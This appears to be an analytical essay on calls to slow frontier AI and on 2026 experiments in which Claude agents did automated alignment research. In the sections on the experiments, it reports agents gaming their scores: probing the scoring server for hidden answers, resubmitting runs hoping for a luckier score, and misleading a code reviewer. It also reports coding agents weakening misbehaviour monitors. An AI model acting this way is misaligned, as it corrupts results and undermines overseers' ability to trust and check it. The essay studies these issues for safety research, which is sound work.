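The simplest objection is that a company worried about the pace of AI can already legally slow down by itself. Favaro and Clark accept that a single developer could pause immediately, but argue that this would mostly change which developer is ahead. If the least careful developers caught up, everyone might be less safe.

This is a good argument against a long pause by one company. It is weaker against a short one, as in Greenblatt's Plan C, although the leading American companies may be too close together for any of them to have much of a lead to give up. If each will slow down only when the others do, all of them can sincerely want a slowdown and still keep racing. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, but no company paused.

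Willison (2026) quotes a different criticism from Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher. Howard opposes slowing AI's self-improvement, but argues that if a company wants a slowdown and has the best model, it should prevent its own staff from using that model. Otherwise the company keeps pulling ahead while it asks others to wait. But a total ban on internal use would also prevent the company from using its best model for alignment research. A company could answer Howard better by allowing alignment research with the model, forbidding work on a successor, and having outside evaluators check that it complies. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI made this promise in its June essay.

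Other critics think the companies want protection from competition. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, days before its June essay. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose a different way to organise safety talks. The Trump administration has called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the exemption the companies sought as broad, although Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

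Amodei had answered a similar charge in August. According to Fortune (2026), he said that whether regulation protects big companies depends on what it contains, and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the frontier companies themselves.

The same test should apply to a slowdown. If governments set a ceiling at the level of today's best models, smaller developers can catch up and the leaders lose their advantage. If governments instead stop all large training runs, the current ranking stays in place, and the leaders can keep selling their models without paying to develop new ones. The companies have not said which of these they want, so it is unclear from their call whether they would gain from a slowdown.

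### The United States and China

None of this would bind Chinese developers. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). But after a summit that month, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. But a dialogue and a reporting channel do not commit either government to slow down or to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, as AI 2040's deal would require.

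## What AI systems have achieved in alignment research so far

Slowing AI development helps most if AI systems can use the extra time to do good alignment research. Anthropic tested this ability in two experiments in 2026. Its Claude models outscored the human researchers in both, but only on problems that a computer can score. Nobody has yet measured how much AI speeds up alignment research as a whole.

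### A weak teacher and a strong student

The first experiment, described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), was on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future system smarter than they are. If the strong model simply copies the weak one, it learns the weak model's mistakes too. Researchers hope that the strong model already has the ability to do better, and that training on flawed answers is enough to bring this out. Leike, an author of the 2026 study, also worked on this problem in 2023 with OpenAI's superalignment team.

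The models had to choose the better of two chatbot replies. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and the student had 4 billion. Let w be the teacher's accuracy, s the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and c the accuracy the same student reaches when it learns from correct answers. The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

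(s − w) / (c − w).

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% if trained on correct answers. If the student reaches 65% when trained on the weak teacher's answers, it has recovered 5 of the 20 points between 60% and 80%, a score of 0.25.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Each copy worked in its own isolated workspace and had access to a forum for sharing findings, a place to store code, and a server that scored each attempt. The copies chose their own ideas, ran the experiments and decided what to try next.

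*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes some of the methods the copies found. One that scored 0.93 searches the student's internal activity, without using any labels, for a pattern that separates good replies from bad ones. It then trains mainly on the examples where this pattern agrees with the teacher. Understanding and verifying such methods took the researchers far less time than inventing them would have taken. This supports Leike's old claim that judging research is easier than doing it, for this kind of problem.

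Anthropic gave each copy a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without these starting points, the copies quickly settled on similar ideas and recovered less than three times as much of the gap as the humans had. Plans that rely on millions of copies may have the same problem, since extra copies add little if they all think alike. The copies also did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps than when the copies planned their own work.

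Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because a general solution could help with work that is hard to check. If people could train a model well using only their own imperfect judgement, they could train automated researchers the same way on tasks that have no automatic score, such as planning a research project.

### How much the 0.97 is worth

The human baseline came from two people working full time for seven days, about 110 hours in total, compared with 800 hours for the agents. The humans only tuned published methods, while the agents could also invent new ones and had the humans' code from the start. Nobody knows how long people would have needed to reach 0.97, so the experiment can't be used to calculate a speedup.

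The five-day figure also excludes human work that made the research possible. Wen and colleagues worked hard to build tests that were difficult to cheat on. They removed patterns that gave away the answers and checked that a model couldn't pass just by remembering its training data. They now expect designing good tests to become the main bottleneck, because agents can generate and try ideas so easily.

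Agents found ways to cheat even on these tests. On maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, without using the teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some agents worked out the hidden answers from the scoring server by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Others trained the same model many times with different random settings and kept the run that happened to score highest. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it found. But none of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when the researchers blocked one trick, the agents found another. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

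The agents could check their scores as often as they liked, so 0.97 is probably somewhat too high even without deliberate cheating. Testing the methods on other problems is fairer. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was twice the human result. Another scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at coding.

Anthropic then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its commercial models. The method raised the score by half a point, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the effect vanished in production, but this was one trial of one method. Anthropic's announcement calls it the agents' most effective method, while Wen and colleagues describe a method that had scored 0.78, well below the agents' best. Wen and colleagues also suspect that their measure of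 the model's preferences was too crude. The trial is therefore weak evidence that such methods can't transfer to large models, but in April there was no evidence that they could.

### Ten kinds of bad behaviour

Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude a broader task in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten alignment failures that AI companies already try to prevent. For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to retrain a small open model to misbehave less. Each attempt got about half an hour of training on one chip. The researchers barred the agents from training the small model on answers from Claude or any other stronger model, so the gains had to come from the agents' methods.

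Each failure had three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. If a model scores b before training and s afterwards, and a perfect score is 1, the training has closed this share of the safety gap:

(s − b) / (1 − b).

The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is low if a method makes little progress on any one of them. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third has an ordinary average of 54% but a geometric mean of 19%. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

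| Failure | What the model does wrong | Safety gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it knows are false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with harmful requests that users have disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
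| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For each of the ten failures, the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and the agents' top method also beat the untrained model there. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to pick one of the leading methods for each failure, and tested it on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the original. The method for deception, which the agents had developed on a model with 2 billion parameters, still worked on one 4.5 times as large.

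The final test used Petri, an open-source tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The retrained models behaved better than the originals on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. These results are the study's best evidence, because neither the agents nor the researchers had used Petri to choose among the methods.

The August study avoids several weaknesses of the April one. Its results cover many behaviours and don't depend on a score that the agents could check as often as they liked. The agents also submitted trained models to a separate evaluator, so they could no longer work out the correct answers by changing their own one at a time. However, the tasks still had automatic scores, and Chen and colleagues say their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

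### From small models to a commercial one

Chen and colleagues also ran agents for a week on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and the agents reduced all ten failures at the same time. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying more than 50 ways to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The best one closed 65% of the safety gap with only about 2,400 training examples, while the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%.

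This is close to what the plans in earlier sections require, since a model helped to align a more capable one. Anthropic estimates that the method was about 15,000 times more efficient than its own production training. But that training has to address more than the ten failures, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment. Sonnet 5 also used Petri scores to choose its method, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The researchers did not check whether the improvements would survive long further training on other tasks.

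In these larger tests, the agents searched for solutions on the large model itself. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the step that failed in April, when Anthropic took a method from a small model and applied it to a commercial one. This matters because an agent can try more than a hundred ideas when each takes half an hour on one chip, but not when each needs a long training run on a frontier model. Chen and colleagues also expect some dangerous failures to appear only after an AI agent has worked for days. If so, alignment research could slow down while capabilities research still gets quick feedback.

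### The contest with 28 researchers

To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The researchers averaged two and a half years' experience, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

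But the humans couldn't test an idea and improve it, while the agents usually made about 150 attempts at each failure. Making more attempts tends to raise the best score even if the ideas are no better. If 150 methods are equally good and luck typically moves each score by 3 points, the highest score will be about 8 points too high.

In Anthropic's summary of the deception results, the size of the agents' advantage over humans depends on which results are compared. The agents closed 85% of the gap, averaged over the best results from several runs, while the humans closed 20%, averaged over all six of their ideas. When Anthropic compares the best method on each side, Claude's is only 20% better.

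In the study, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea, and 8.6 hours on the four failures where a human idea passed the capability check and scored above zero. That is about as long as the humans had, so the agents were not much faster in calendar time, but they were much cheaper. Five agents at $4 an hour each cost about $128 for 6.4 hours, excluding the chips they used for training, while one researcher at $150 an hour could cost $1,200 for an eight-hour day.

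Chen and colleagues also ran the agents 30 times starting from a human idea and 30 times without one, and found no clear difference. They suggest that agents may not need experienced researchers to guide them on problems like these. But the agents always started by reading what humans had published, and mostly worked from that. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique. When the researchers required more originality, the resulting method did better than usual in Petri's tests of power seeking and worse in its tests of sycophancy.

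### Cheating by the agents

Chen and colleagues used Claude to review the records of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its code. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became the method that the researchers reported.

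The true number may be higher, since the researchers may have missed some cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning. Anthropic accepts that future models might not do this.

Agents that share a forum could copy one another's ways of cheating. Separating them might limit this, but it would probably also reduce their progress, because sharing results seems to make them more productive. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in a single run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 23% to 17%.

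Cheating can also affect safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened systems meant to flag AI misbehaviour.

### How much research AI can do on its own

Outside these experiments, most of the evidence covers AI research in general. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how often its own agents completed tasks without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

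AI agents' success depends heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. In alignment research too, an average success rate could hide a type of work that agents do poorly.

OpenAI's agents also work long hours. In October they ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays for each researcher's day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If an hour of an agent's work were worth an hour of a person's, each researcher would now be doing the work of 6.7 people. The researchers' own answers suggest far less. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best agents. If 60% of a team with agents is as good as the whole team without them,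 the labour acceleration is

1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.7.

This question is about a hypothetical trade, but 1.7 is close to Redwood's estimate of 1.55 for Anthropic earlier in the year.

The Rundown AI reports that in interviews, OpenAI's researchers also criticised how agents choose what to do in research and complained about sloppy AI output. They attributed a sample of the ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model to people, but said that agents had helped to produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the agents. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers no, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval.

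The models are still improving quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, which evaluates AI models, write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic's two experiments used models that are no longer its best, so its current ones might do better.

METR has also made the most direct measurement of research speed. In an assessment published in November, it found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the company's historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But METR did not compare groups working with and without AI, and readers can't see much of the evidence it considered most useful, because Anthropic had it removed from the published version.

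### Why none of these is a safety speedup

OpenAI's success rates don't show how much time AI saves, because people also spend time checking the work. Suppose a task takes a person h hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and the person needs c hours to check the agent's work. If a failed attempt is useless and the person then does the task alone, the speedup is

h / (c + (1 − p) × h).

For a three-hour task with a 46% success rate, fifteen minutes of checking gives a speedup of 1.6, and an hour gives about 1.15. With two hours of checking, the person would have been faster without the agent. The break-even checking time is the success rate times the task length, or about 1 hour and 23 minutes.

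AI agents save very little time on alignment research that takes almost as long to check as to do, even if they usually succeed. In October, OpenAI withdrew three of its AI-written mathematics manuscripts because of a sign error, one day after releasing them. People can find such a mistake because a proof has definite steps, but a flawed argument about how a future AI's goals might change could go undetected for years.

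METR's figure of 1.9 measures the speed of capabilities progress, so converting it into a safety speedup requires guesses. Under Redwood's rough formula from the first section, progress at 1.9 times the old rate corresponds to a labour acceleration of about 4.7, which Greenblatt's 0.6 rule converts into a safety speedup of about 2.5. If one starts from the OpenAI survey instead, the same rule gives about 1.4. Both estimates are below the average of about 3 that Greenblatt expects for a later period, and neither comes from observing alignment research.

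EconoTimes reports that the effort OpenAI's researchers put into safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, a larger absolute increase than in any other area the company tracked. OpenAI attributes the growth to new staff, transfers from other teams and the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. The company is probably doing more alignment research as a result, but the increase in effort doesn't show that AI has made the research faster.

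Anthropic's experiments show that AI can take over some alignment work, so the overall speedup depends on what share of the research AI can do. By Amdahl's law, even if AI did its share instantly, that share would have to be at least two thirds for a speedup of 3. It would have to be at least 95% for Safer-1's multiplier of 20 in AI 2027, and 99.5% for Safer-3's multiplier of 200. Nobody has estimated this share for alignment research, and it could be well under half, since people still chose the problem, built the tests and checked for cheating in both experiments.

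### What it would take to measure one

A good study of how much AI agents speed up alignment research would randomly assign real projects to researchers with or without the agents. Both groups would have the same computing power and work until their results reached the same quality. The study would measure the time from when somebody chose the question to when other researchers trusted the answer, since a shorter period would leave out the slow steps that limit the overall speedup.

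The projects would have to include conceptual questions as well as experiments. Experts could judge the results without knowing which group had produced them. The organisers could plant errors in some of the papers to test whether the experts could recognise bad work, much as Leike once proposed. They could also include questions whose answers a few researchers know but have not yet published.

Such a study would need a lot of projects, because some take much longer than others for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose a typical project takes anywhere from about half to twice the median time, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.8 in the logarithm of its length. To have an 80% chance of detecting an r-fold difference in speed, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

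2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.8² / (ln r)² projects.

A study would need 21 projects per group to detect a doubling of speed, and 61 per group to distinguish a threefold speedup from a twofold one. If each project takes three months without AI, the group without agents would need more than five years of researchers' time even in the smaller study.

Many researchers could work in parallel, so the study could finish within months. But OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so researchers might be using much better models by the time the results were ready. A company could address this by continuously assigning a small share of its alignment projects to a group without agents. Researchers in that group would have to give up tools they value highly, but the company would learn whether the speedup was growing. If it then slowed down capabilities research, it would also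 have some idea of how much alignment research it could do during the slowdown.
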